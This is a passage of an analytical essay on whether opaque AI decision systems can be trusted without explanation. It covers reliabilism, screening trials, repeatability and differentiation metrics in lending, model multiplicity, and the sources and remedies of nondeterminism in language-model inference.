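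These results give a screening programme like Sweden's good grounds to use this software in this way, even if no radiologist can explain a score of 10. London's argument seems right here. If the programme had to choose between a faithful explanation of every score and the results of this trial, it should choose the trial results.

But the MASAI trial does not support letting the software work alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It also tested only one version, Transpara 1.7. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The newer version looks better, but it also changes which women get a second radiologist, and MASAI did not test that arrangement.

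The trial also did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. A July 2026 position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, suggests that detecting the extra cancers was a real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sánchez regards the effect on both outcomes as unknown, which is the safer reading because finding a small cancer early could save a life or could be overdiagnosis.

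The trial also shows a weakness in Durán's definition of reliability as giving true outputs most of the time. About 8 in every 1,000 women in the AI group had cancer, including both cancers found at screening and interval cancers. A program that labelled every woman cancer-free would therefore be right more than 99% of the time but never find a cancer. The definition also needs to require that a model can tell positive cases from negative ones, which is why the trial reported sensitivity and specificity separately.

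### From the average to one person

MASAI measured how well screening worked across tens of thousands of women, and its headline figures can mislead a woman who is called back about her own chance of having cancer. For every 1,000 women in the AI group, screening recalled about 6 who had cancer. With a specificity of 98.5%, it also recalled about 15 of the roughly 992 women without cancer. So only about 3 in 10 recalled women had cancer.

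Reliabilists can reply that she can still learn something from the average, as long as she uses the right one. Three in ten is a good reason to have further tests, but not to start chemotherapy. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma add that estimates of uncertainty could be another indicator of reliability. For instance, a lending model might flag an applicant when its data included few similar ones, so that a loan officer could take over. Such estimates would help, but the bank would have to test these too on groups of past cases. The declined applicant could not tell from them whether the model had made a mistake about her.

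It is also unclear which average success rate should justify trust in a particular score. The same score comes from "the bank's model", "the bank's model used on self-employed people" and "the bank's model used on self-employed people under 30 during a recession". Each description picks out a different process, which may have a different success rate. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and reliabilism faced it long before anyone applied the theory to software.

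*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines studies of AI systems working alone and finds an average score of about 0.89 on the same ranking measure as before, but the score in a new setting would probably fall anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. Someone who knows only that a clinic uses "AI for mammograms" therefore knows fairly little about how well it works there.

Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose recommendations often differed from those of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark despite its reported success in the United States. The natural reply to the generality problem is to specify the version, task, people and procedure before testing. This works well for a trial like MASAI, but it leaves open how narrow the group should be, and a bank could choose the group that makes its model look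 best. The bank should at least report results for the groups where the model does worst. As the groups get narrower, they eventually become too small to measure, and a group that contains only the applicant has no useful success rate.

### Changing conditions and missing outcomes

A model can be reliable when the bank tests it and unreliable a few years later. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, so when their scans are unclear, the algorithm correctly leans towards a serious diagnosis based on their postcode. Then the factory closes and the risk falls, but the algorithm keeps giving the postcode the same weight, and patients have operations they do not need.

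Computational reliabilism has an answer, because it treats all such trust as provisional. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) calls the reasons for it "defeasible", meaning that later evidence can overturn them. If errors persist, people should stop calling the algorithm reliable, but this depends on somebody noticing the errors. In the factory case, a surgeon who removes a harmless tumour will probably count the operation as a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can reveal this kind of overtreatment, and even the MASAI trial did not measure overdiagnosis. Monitoring may also fail in more ordinary cases. Sánchez describes a sepsis model already in use in hospitals that scored only 0.63 when outside researchers tested it, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance.

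In many decisions, the correct answer is never known. Cancer usually becomes apparent eventually, and MASAI could count interval cancers because the team followed the women for long enough. But the bank sees whether people repay only if it lends to them. If it refuses someone who would have repaid, its data will never show the mistake. Employers have a harder problem because they would have to agree on what a good hire is before they could count the good candidates they rejected. Schuster and Boge's ground-truth problem, which makes explanations hard to check, therefore makes reliability hard to check too.

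Lenders can get some of the missing data if they are willing to pay for it. The bank could lend to a small random sample of people who scored between 0.35 and 0.40. If they repaid about as often as those just above the cutoff, the bank would know that it was refusing too many people. Where no such experiment is possible, organisations can only rely on other indicators. Durán and Formanek accept this for climate science, where scarce data make validation difficult and researchers must rely more on expert knowledge. This is reasonable, but by their own account it gives weaker grounds for trust, so an organisation that has only its experts' judgement should claim less for its model than one that has run a trial.

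### Reliable but unjust

A lending model might predict default very accurately by using people's postcodes. If people in some postcodes default more often because they have long had worse jobs and schools, many people would think it unjust to refuse them loans on that basis even though the model is reliable, and greater accuracy would not address that objection.

Durán and Jongsma agree that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting on an output. Their example is an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis. When it reports a higher risk, some doctors give antibiotics at once, while others wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the prediction and put safety first. Doctors and families still have to decide whether to treat at once by discussing risks and values. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*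 (2026) likewise treats reliability as necessary for fairness, on the grounds that an unreliable model will almost inevitably treat people unfairly, but leaves further moral questions open.

The theory does not claim to make decisions just, so the objection does not refute its main claim. But its separation of belief from action suits a hospital better than a bank. A doctor can believe a prediction and still decide against the treatment, whereas the bank refuses the loan without discussion because the score of 0.37 is below 0.40. Even in medicine, belief and action can't always be separated. Véliz and colleagues point out that an algorithm that recommends chemotherapy may contain a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, which neither the doctor nor the patient can find in a black box. The law may also entitle people to reasons, however reliable the system is.

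### Validation as a rival to explanation

In *Beyond Explainability* (2025), the legal scholars Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel use a similar argument to propose that regulators make validation a central requirement, because it can work even where explanation is too costly or technically impossible. They sort systems by whether they are valid and whether they are explainable. A valid but opaque system, such as a well-tested diagnostic tool, can be acceptable in high-stakes use. An explainable system that has not yet passed validation belongs in trials and regulatory sandboxes, where developers can test it under supervision. A system that is neither is the most dangerous and may need a ban.

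They propose measures including testing before and after deployment, independent auditors, shared standards and legal liability for failures. This is much more than PDPC asks for in paragraph 3.30, and it would give the declined applicant better protection. They also warn against using validation as an excuse to keep systems opaque, and want developers to provide explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant.

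Two parts of the proposal need more work. Its example of a system that is neither valid nor explainable is a credit scorer trained on incomplete or biased data, and nobody can find the source of the bias without an explanation. Validation could show that the scorer is biased, but the bank would need some idea of how it works to repair it. The proposal also defines validation as ensuring that outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. A regulator would have to require evidence of each, or banks could be tempted to supply only evidence of consistency, which is by far the cheapest to produce.

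### When explanation fails under ideal conditions

Explanation can fail even if someone understands the decision model. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) shows how, using a mathematical model of two people who are honest, motivated and able to communicate perfectly. One knows an idea that the other does not. To explain it, the first person has to find a concept they both already know and build a path from it to the new idea. This is hard because neither knows in advance which concepts they share.

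In the simplest version, the explainer tries one concept after another in no special order. If the explainer knows N concepts and K of them are shared, the expected number of attempts until one works is

$$E(T) = \frac{N}{K+1}$$

Among 300 concepts, finding a shared one takes 100 attempts on average if 2 are shared, and 10 if 29 are shared. A bank's data scientist may be able to explain a model to another data scientist over lunch, but share too few concepts with an applicant to explain it in a phone call.

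Each failure also makes it seem less likely that they share anything useful. Suppose every amount of overlap, from none to complete, is equally likely at the start. The first attempt then has a 1 in 2 chance of working. If it fails, the second has a 1 in 3 chance, the third 1 in 4 and the fourth 1 in 5. If a successful explanation is worth slightly less than five times the effort of an attempt, they should stop after three failures, even though a shared concept may still exist.

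After that, the listener has to trust the explainer or do without the idea. Truong and colleagues call trust an inferior substitute, because someone who accepts an idea on trust cannot adapt it or pass it on properly. They also worry that language models will win people's trust with explanations that sound good but are false. Their result supports the view that people will sometimes have to trust without understanding. It doesn't show which systems deserve that trust, so the bank would still have to show that its model is reliable. It also assumes that the explainer understands the idea, but nobody at the bank does.

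### Where repeatability fits in

Computational reliabilism and the case for validation both give good reasons to trust some black boxes. But they apply only to systems that someone has shown to be reliable, whereas PDPC asks, as a fallback, for evidence of repeatability. In Durán's long list of indicators, the closest item to repeatability is "replicability of results", an example of social scrutiny alongside debate and testing, and even that seems closer to reproducibility.

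To use the reliability argument, the bank needs to know how often people with scores like 0.37 would have repaid, which groups the model does worse on, and whether it has stayed accurate since it was last tested. The bank can't learn any of this by running the model again and getting 0.37 a second time. The cancer algorithm in the factory example would pass a repeatability test even after the factory closed, because it would give the same patient the same wrong diagnosis every time.

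## What repeatability measures and what it leaves out

A bank that follows PDPC's advice and documents repeatability needs something to write down. A simple method is to run the same applications several times and find each applicant's most common answer. The repeatability score is the share of runs that gave that answer, averaged over the applicants. Here are four applicants and five runs:

| Applicant | Answers in five runs | Share with the most common answer |
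|---|---|---|
| A | 5 decline | 1.0 |
| B | 5 approve | 1.0 |
| C | 4 approve, 1 decline | 0.8 |
| D | 3 approve, 2 decline | 0.6 |

The average is 0.85. For C cases and K runs, the score is

$$R = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\max_a n_{c,a}}{K}$$

where $n_{c,a}$ is the number of runs in which case c got answer a.

A score of 0.85 is less impressive than it looks, because the score can't fall below 0.6. With two possible answers and five runs, the most common answer always has at least three runs. A bank that tossed a coin for every run would score about 0.69 on average. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a harsher scale, (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which an AI agent succeeds at a task. An even split scores 0 and a unanimous result scores 1. With p as the share of approvals instead, applicant D scores 0.04 and the four applicants average 0.60. On either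 scale, an agent that fails the same task every time gets a consistency score of 1.

### How little a few runs prove

Applicant A got the same answer five times, which at 95% confidence rules out only deviation rates above about 45%. If each run had a 45% chance of giving a different answer, all five would still agree about 1 time in 20, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. After n identical answers, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n once n is above about 30.

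| Identical runs | Highest deviation rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Testing more applicants improves the estimate of how often answers change on average, but not the estimate for any one person. If 32 applicants each got five identical answers, the bank would have 160 consistent runs and could put the average rate of change below about 2%. One borderline applicant whose answer changed 45% of the time would add only 1.4 points to that average, so she could easily be among the 32.

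Repeated runs matter most for systems whose outputs vary, such as language models. For an ordinary credit formula, engineers can see from the code that the same input should give the same score, so a few runs mainly confirm that the software works. In both cases, the bank learns only how the system behaves under the conditions it tested. Five consecutive runs on one machine give little evidence of how the system will behave next month, after an update.

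Repeatability scores also don't measure how a model responds to input changes that shouldn't matter. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) tests language models on multiple-choice questions about social groups. Rerunning the questions changed at most 4.2% of a model's choices, but swapping the order of the answer options changed between 38% and 73% across the same models. On questions with enough information to settle the answer, even the weakest model was right 50% of the time, against 33% for chance, so the models weren't simply guessing. If a lender gave such a model a list of options, it could score well on repeatability even though its choices depended heavily on which option came first.

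### Consistent and wrong

Statisticians split the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts. Suppose a lender's model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay, and that 90% of people with records like hers do repay. Write p for that true chance, p̂ for the model's estimate, and Y for what happens, with 1 for repayment and 0 for default. If the estimate varies from run to run independently of what the applicant later does, then

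$$E[(Y-\hat p)^2] = \underbrace{(E[\hat p]-p)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{irreducible noise}}$$

Bias is how far the estimate is off on average. Variance is how much the estimate spreads around its own average. The last term remains even for a perfect estimate, because some people with good records still default.

If the model's estimates average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the squared bias is 0.09, the variance 0.01 and the noise 0.09, for an expected error of 0.19. Repeatability concerns only the variance. If the lender averaged enough runs to get 0.60 every time, the expected error would fall only to 0.18. A rival model that varied as much from run to run as the original but averaged 0.90 would have an expected error of 0.10, making it much better than the averaged model despite being less repeatable.

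Fixing the random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices, reduces error even less than averaging does. The lender then gets the same draw every time, perhaps 0.50 or perhaps 0.70. The variation no longer shows up in a repeatability test, but the expected error across all the draws the lender might have fixed is still 0.19.

"Bias" here means any systematic error, discriminatory or not. A rule that refuses loans to everyone from one postcode is both systematically wrong and discriminatory if those people would have repaid, yet it gives the same result every time. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) note in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* that even separately trained models can agree perfectly and all be wrong.

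### A perfect score for approving everyone

Han (2026) gives the starkest example in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*. The score Han calls "current outcome reproducibility" is what PDPC calls repeatability, because the same organisation reruns its own system.

In the paper's fourth study, Han took 32 real applications for home-equity credit from a public dataset. An earlier model, a simple logistic regression, had denied 12 of them, referred 10 and approved 10. Han gave each application's five credit attributes to Llama 3.2, a small open language model with 3 billion parameters, and asked it to deny, refer or approve each one. Han set the temperature, which controls how random the model's wording is, to zero. The language model approved all 32 applicants in all five runs, including the 12 whom the earlier model had denied. Its repeatability was 1.000, and even the full text of its replies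 was identical across runs.

Those denials came from a model, not from a record of who defaulted, so they don't prove that all 12 approvals were mistakes. But a system that approves everyone isn't using the applications. Han also proves that a tester can't catch this by looking at how often each applicant's answers agree. A system that gives every applicant the right answer every time gets the same score as one that gives everybody the same answer. To tell them apart, the tester has to compare answers across at least two cases whose right answers differ.

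Han's differentiation score does this. It takes each applicant's most common answer and measures how evenly those answers spread over the L actions available:

$$D = -\frac{1}{\ln L}\sum_a q_a \ln q_a$$

Here $q_a$ is the share of applicants whose most common answer is a. (An action that nobody gets adds zero. For tests that cover several kinds of decision, Han averages D over the kinds.) The score is 0 when everyone gets the same answer and 1 when the answers spread evenly. In one configuration, the system denied 30 of the 32 applicants and referred the other two, so

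$$D = -\frac{0.9375\ln 0.9375 + 0.0625\ln 0.0625}{\ln 3} = \frac{0.234}{1.099} = 0.213$$

The earlier model's split of 12, 10 and 10 would score 0.997, although Han chose the sample to be nearly balanced.

Differentiation doesn't measure accuracy either. A lender that sorted applicants into three equal groups by surname would score 1, and if 32 applicants all deserved a loan, an accurate lender would score low. The score is most useful on test cases where the bank already knows the answers should differ.

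### When a better score means a worse system

Han's second study used 32 invented cases, eight each in credit, trading, money-laundering alerts and portfolio rebalancing. Han ran them through chains of between one and 50 AI agents, all built on the same small Llama model. In the longer chains, only the first few agents read the case. Later agents read reports from earlier ones, and a final agent made the decision. The fourth study repeated these chains on the real applications. Some of the results:

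| Cases | Agents | Temperature | Repeatability | Differentiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 1 | Not set | 0.912 | 0.324 |
| Invented | 5 | Not set | 0.750 | 0.336 |
| Invented | 40 | Not set | 0.875 | 0.086 |
| Real | 1 | Zero | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Real | 10 | Zero | 0.981 | 0.804 |
| Real | 10 | Not set | 0.619 | 0.615 |
| Real | 50 | Not set | 0.744 | 0.213 |

On the invented cases, repeatability dropped at five agents and recovered at forty, but by then the chain barely distinguished between cases. The single agent had cleared some money-laundering alerts and escalated others, while the forty-agent chain escalated all eight. The chain was more consistent partly because it gave fewer different answers, and someone who measured only repeatability would have seen only the recovery.

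The two scores don't always conflict. Ten agents with the temperature set to zero did well on both, returning 15 denials, 15 referrals and two approvals. Without that setting, the same ten-agent design scored 0.619 for repeatability, not far above the average of 0.556 expected from choosing one of three actions at random over five runs.

With the temperature at zero, a one-agent system and a ten-agent system both had perfect repeatability scores of 1.000 on the 32 invented cases. But they agreed on only 16 of them. On the other 16, at least one system was wrong, and the repeatability scores gave no way to tell which.

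A system can also give the same answer repeatedly even when its process varies between runs. In a separate set of ten repetitions, the agents' written records differed at every stage in all 32 cases, but the final answer stayed the same in seven. Different wording needn't mean different reasoning, so Han also tried a looser test, which counted two runs as equivalent if they mentioned the same numbers and the same possible actions at each stage. On this test, 25% of cases passed with one agent and none passed with five or more. When the test compared only the actions, 56% passed with one agent and 3% with five.

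This test gets harder to pass as stages are added, whatever the agents do, and it doesn't distinguish a number that refers to debt from one that refers to income. Failing it therefore doesn't always mean that the reasoning changed. But the results do give an investigator a reason not to assume that a rerun with the same answer reached it in the same way.

The experiments don't show how often lenders' systems fail like this. The samples were small, and adding agents also changed how many calls the system made and how much text it processed. The differentiation scores were also unstable. For a larger Llama model with 8 billion parameters, one score rose from 0.214 to 0.414 when Han recalculated it from three runs instead of five. Both Llama models are far weaker than the leading commercial ones. Han also ran one commercial model, Claude Sonnet 5, on the invented cases. Its differentiation score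 started much higher, at 0.749, but still fell by 68% in the longest chain Han gave it. Still, one example, even from a weak model, is enough to show that a perfectly repeatable lending system may not work.

### The models the bank could have trained

Suppose the bank's model passes both tests by giving different answers to different people and the same answer to each person every time. The declined applicant could still have been unlucky. Training a model usually involves random choices, and it always depends on which past borrowers are in the data. A different random seed or sample would have produced a different model, perhaps just as accurate, which might have approved her. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

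Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, measured how many mortgage decisions in California change when a model is retrained. They trained a small neural network, then retrained it with a new random seed and set the approval cutoff by the same rule. Of 69,370 decisions on test applications, 2,503 (3.6%) changed. On tasks involving income, employment and hospital readmission, between 3.4% and 8.0% changed.

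Zhang and Chu also kept the original network and changed only the arithmetic used to run it. At most 31 decisions changed on any task, except in low-precision formats, which changed up to 860. A repeatability test checks for small instabilities of this sort in a finished model. It can't detect the effect of the training seed, because the bank trains the model once and then keeps it fixed. On mortgages, that effect was at least 80 times larger than the effect of arithmetic alone. They retrained the network only once, so other seeds might have changed more or fewer decisions. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), models trained on the same data with different seeds disagreed on 9.5% of decisions, averaged over six pairs.

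Less accurate models can disagree with each other more often. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical diagnosis, cites a rule of thumb that two independently trained models disagree about as often as each is wrong. By this rule, if a model misdiagnoses 10% of patients, a retrained version would give roughly 10% of patients a different diagnosis.

Predictions about crime are much less accurate than that, and some of the multiplicity results are alarming. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 models on resampled versions of COMPAS, the dataset about criminal defendants. They measured self-consistency, the chance that two of the models, picked at random, agree about a person. If the models split into groups of $B_0$ and $B_1$ out of B, this is

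$$SC = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

Self-consistency is 1 when the vote is unanimous and 0.495 when the 101 models split 51 to 50. It was below 0.7 for about half the defendants, which means that at least 19 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter, it was about 0.5, so the models split almost evenly and the prediction was effectively random. Any one of the models would still have passed a repeatability test, because each always gives the same answer to the same input.

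*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) searches for rival models that are almost as accurate as the best one. On one COMPAS task, a rival within one percentage point of the best model's error rate gave 17% of people a different prediction, and 44% got a different prediction from at least one such rival. On a related task about violent crime, 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants got a different prediction from at least one such rival.

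### How bad the disagreement has to be

Similarly accurate models can still agree about most people, so these results don't mean that most decisions are arbitrary. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They built 78 similarly accurate models and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people.

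Two models that are each wrong about 30% of people could disagree about up to 60% of them, if they were never wrong about the same person. The Catalan models were mostly wrong about the same people, even though they weighted the inputs very differently. They may have agreed more than the COMPAS models because Singh and Castillo put extra requirements on them. For instance, progress in rehabilitation could never raise a person's risk score, and the models had to have similar gaps in error rates between groups.

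Most of the disagreement concerned people close to the cutoff. This is some comfort to most applicants, but not to one who scored 0.37 when the bank lends at 0.40. To find out whether she was refused by chance, the bank could retrain the model a hundred times and count how many versions approve her. Explaining the existing model wouldn't answer this question any better than rerunning it would, because even a faithful explanation of why that model refused her leaves out the equally good model that would have approved her. The Catalan models were simple scoring systems that a person could read, and they still disagreed about 30% of people.

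One way to deal with such cases is to withhold a prediction. Cooper and colleagues let the models vote but made no prediction when self-consistency fell below 0.75. On a dataset about people's incomes, the error rate was 8% for the cases they kept and close to 40% for those they set aside, compared with 17% for a typical single model. A bank using this rule could send the applications it set aside to a loan officer, but on the COMPAS dataset the rule would have set aside almost half the cases.

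Singh and Castillo instead gave each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produced. Compared with their ordinary models, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly classed as likely to reoffend from 43.0% to 27.8%, but increased the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. They argue that prisoners should get the benefit of the doubt when the consequence is punishment. A bank using the same policy for loans would approve anyone whom at least one good model approves, and would have to decide how many extra defaults it could accept.

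### Human underwriters

People are often much less consistent than software. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) point out in *Noise* that organisations assign cases to professionals more or less arbitrarily and expect them to treat identical cases alike. A noise audit tests whether they do by giving several professionals the same cases.

strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* describes an audit at an insurance company. The median difference between the prices that underwriters set for identical policies was 55%. For claims adjusters who assessed identical claims, the median difference in payouts was 43%. When researchers asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was 10%.

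The best argument for valuing repeatability in its own right is that a fixed model stops decisions from varying with who makes them. If two people with the same finances apply to the same bank on the same day, it seems unfair for one to get a loan and the other not, just because different loan officers handled their applications. The variance in human judgements is also real error, and it costs an insurer money when a quote is too high to win the business or too low to cover the risk.

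But the audit compared different underwriters, not the same underwriter on different days. The closest equivalent for software is to compare models trained with different seeds, and those models also disagree with each other. A bank that freezes one model is in effect sending every application to the same underwriter. This makes its treatment of applicants more consistent, but the bank still has to show that it picked a good model. And an applicant whom the model misjudges can't get a better decision from another underwriter at the bank.

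### What AI Verify checks

AI Verify, Singapore's testing programme, requires very little of this. The *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI* is a checklist based on 11 principles, and repeatability is one item under reproducibility. The organisation runs the model several times on the same input and checks that the outputs stay within limits the system's owner accepts. It then ticks "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and keeps a document as evidence.

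The framework sets no minimum number of runs and no pass mark for this check. The bank could run four applications five times each, accept 0.85, and tick "yes". According to a note, the check isn't relevant to retraining, so it would not detect the effect of a new seed.

The checks rely on documents, at least in the versions of the toolkit that outsiders have described. *An Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes in Singapore and Worldwide (Part 1)* (Lai, Lim and colleagues, 2024) describes AI Verify as a voluntary self-assessment that included technical tests only for fairness, explainability and robustness, and process checks for everything else.

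The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023), a sample report on an imaginary company's credit-risk model, illustrates this. The toolkit calculated SHAP values and charted the eight features that most affected the model. For repeatability and reproducibility, it relied on 15 process checks. The company had completed five of these, but not the one for repeatability. Automating the explanation but not the repeatability test seems backwards, since a program can rerun a model far more easily than it can explain one.

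The testing framework also says that other measures, such as accountability and transparent communication, may be necessary where nobody can explain how a black-box model produced a particular output. It doesn't mention repeatability there, although that was the only substitute PDPC named in 2020.

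## Why a past decision can be hard to rerun

Suppose the bank refused the applicant in March and she complains in September. To rerun the March decision, the bank needs everything that could have affected the result.

| What the bank has to keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers the model learned in training | A retrained model may give her a different score |
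| Code, including the cutoff and any rules applied to the score | The same score may lead to a different decision |
| Her inputs, exactly as the model received them | Someone may have corrected or updated her file |
| Retrieved data, such as a credit report | The credit bureau may now return a different report |
| Settings, such as a language model's temperature and instructions | The model may choose its words differently |
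| Random seed | A model that picks words at random may pick others |
| Computing environment, meaning the chips, the software versions and how the system groups requests | Rounding may change the result |

Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that a random seed cannot keep a web page or a database row from changing. To replay its decision, the bank therefore has to save the credit report it received in March and feed that copy to the model, because requesting the report again would make it a new decision.

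### A small model that replays exactly

A conventional credit model is easy to replay if the bank has kept it. In his third study, Han trained a logistic regression with five inputs on 5,808 credit records, then retrained it on 7,745 with the same code and cutoffs. The two versions ranked people almost equally well on 1,937 other applications (0.7901 and 0.7899), but they made different decisions on 23 of those applications.

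One of the 23 had a risk score of 0.5580 under the old version and was denied, because the policy was to deny anyone at 0.55 or above. The refreshed version gave a score of 0.5488, which meant referring the application instead. Han ran each version ten times, and neither version's score or decision changed between runs. A lender that had kept only the refreshed version would pass a repeatability test but could not reproduce the denial.

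The score had changed by only 0.0092. All 23 applicants started within 0.0161 of a cutoff, and their scores changed no more than a typical applicant's. So rerunning a decision on the wrong version of the model could reproduce the original decision for most people, but might not for those closest to a cutoff, who have the most reason to complain.

Keeping the old version also let Han check the stated reasons for the denial. In three tests, Han changed one input at a time, and each change turned the denial into a referral, as the stated reasons implied. The refreshed version could not have confirmed those reasons, because it would not have denied the application. A bank that wants to tell someone what would have changed a past decision therefore needs the version of the model that made it. A logistic regression with five inputs consists of fewer than twenty numbers, so storage costs are not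 a good reason to discard it.

### How rounding changes a language model's answer

With a language model, the bank could keep the weights, the instructions and the applicant's data and still get a different answer. Because of rounding, this can happen even at a temperature of zero, when the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word).

Computers store fractions with limited precision. Many language models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example that adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders:

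$$(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 \;\rightarrow\; 0.0043 + 1 \;\rightarrow\; 1.0078$$

$$(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 \;\rightarrow\; 1 + 0.0027 \;\rightarrow\; 1$$

The true sum is 1.0043. In the first order, the computer adds the two small numbers together first, and their sum is big enough to round up. In the second, it adds them one at a time and rounds each one away. At 32-bit precision, both orders give the same result for these three numbers, though not for every set of numbers.

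A language model adds up long lists of numbers like this for every token. The order of addition depends partly on how many requests the server is handling, because the server processes several together in a batch. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *CoRun* with a two-processor chip that has to add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. If there is only one request, the chip gives a + b to one processor and c + d to the other, then adds the two results. If there are four requests, both processors are busy without splitting any request, so each adds all four numbers for a request from left to right. The first method computes (a + b) + (c + d) and the second computes ((a + b) + c) + d, which may round differently.

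Yuan and colleagues give a slightly different explanation, that the order depends on how the chip schedules its parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues against this common explanation. The company multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got identical results every time. When it changed the batch size, the result for the same row changed. The chip is therefore not behaving randomly, but the effect looks random to a customer, who has no control over how many other people are using the service.

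Most of these differences are too small to matter unless two tokens are almost equally likely. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under another configuration, the probabilities were 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have", so the model produced a different word.

Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single change can alter the rest of the answer. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then again in changing batches. The two answers to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most diverged almost immediately.

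*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that rounding noticeably shifts probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 but has much less effect on those near 0 or 1. This suggests that the risk of getting a different decision on a rerun depends on how a lender uses the model. If the model answers only "approve" or "decline" and gives one of them a probability near 1, rounding will rarely change the decision. If it first writes several pages of reasoning, there are many more chances for a near tie between possible next words, where rounding could change which one it picks.

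### How much the answers vary

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each set to always pick the most likely token. They ran each model under 12 configurations, which combined two types of graphics chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. Accuracy varied most for a reasoning model on 30 problems from a mathematics competition. Its standard deviation across the 12 configurations was about 9 percentage points in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and zero at 32-bit precision.

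The 9-point figure overstates how much accuracy usually varies, because with 30 problems each answer is worth more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point. But average accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. More than 90% of those 500 problems produced different text under at least two configurations at 16-bit precision, compared with 2.2% at 32-bit. For an applicant who wants her own decision replayed, these differences in text matter more than the variation in accuracy, although different text doesn't always mean a different decision.

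Using 32-bit precision throughout doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose storing the weights at 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation. This uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit precision, and the text still differs on some problems, but on fewer than 3.4% of them.

Thinking Machines Lab tried to eliminate differences between repeated runs of a model. It asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so at this point the answers differed only in wording.

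The company then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the fix increased the time to produce 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some improvements.

### Progress on deterministic serving

Other developers have since reduced the slowdown. Later in September 2025, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. The mode ran 34% slower on average than normal operation, and LMSYS still recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

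One request for a deterministic answer can slow every request processed with it, which an average slowdown doesn't show. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang, which produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and output fell to 415 tokens per second. A bank that needed deterministic answers from a shared server would slow down the other customers too.

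Their alternative, LLM-42, generates text at full speed and then checks it. The system recomputes recent tokens in blocks of a fixed size, so the order of addition is always the same. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back to the last one that did and continues from there. For more than half of requests, it never had to go back. It checks only requests that need a deterministic answer, so a bank could use checking for credit decisions but not for its marketing chatbot.

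CoRun, which Zhao and colleagues published in August 2026, keeps the batch size constant instead. It processes each prompt separately, then fills empty places in the batch with dummy tokens while it generates answers. It produced 15% to 324% more output than a system that used the Thinking Machines approach. But it wastes most of its work when few requests are running, so it suits a lender that scores thousands of applications overnight better than one that answers them as they arrive.

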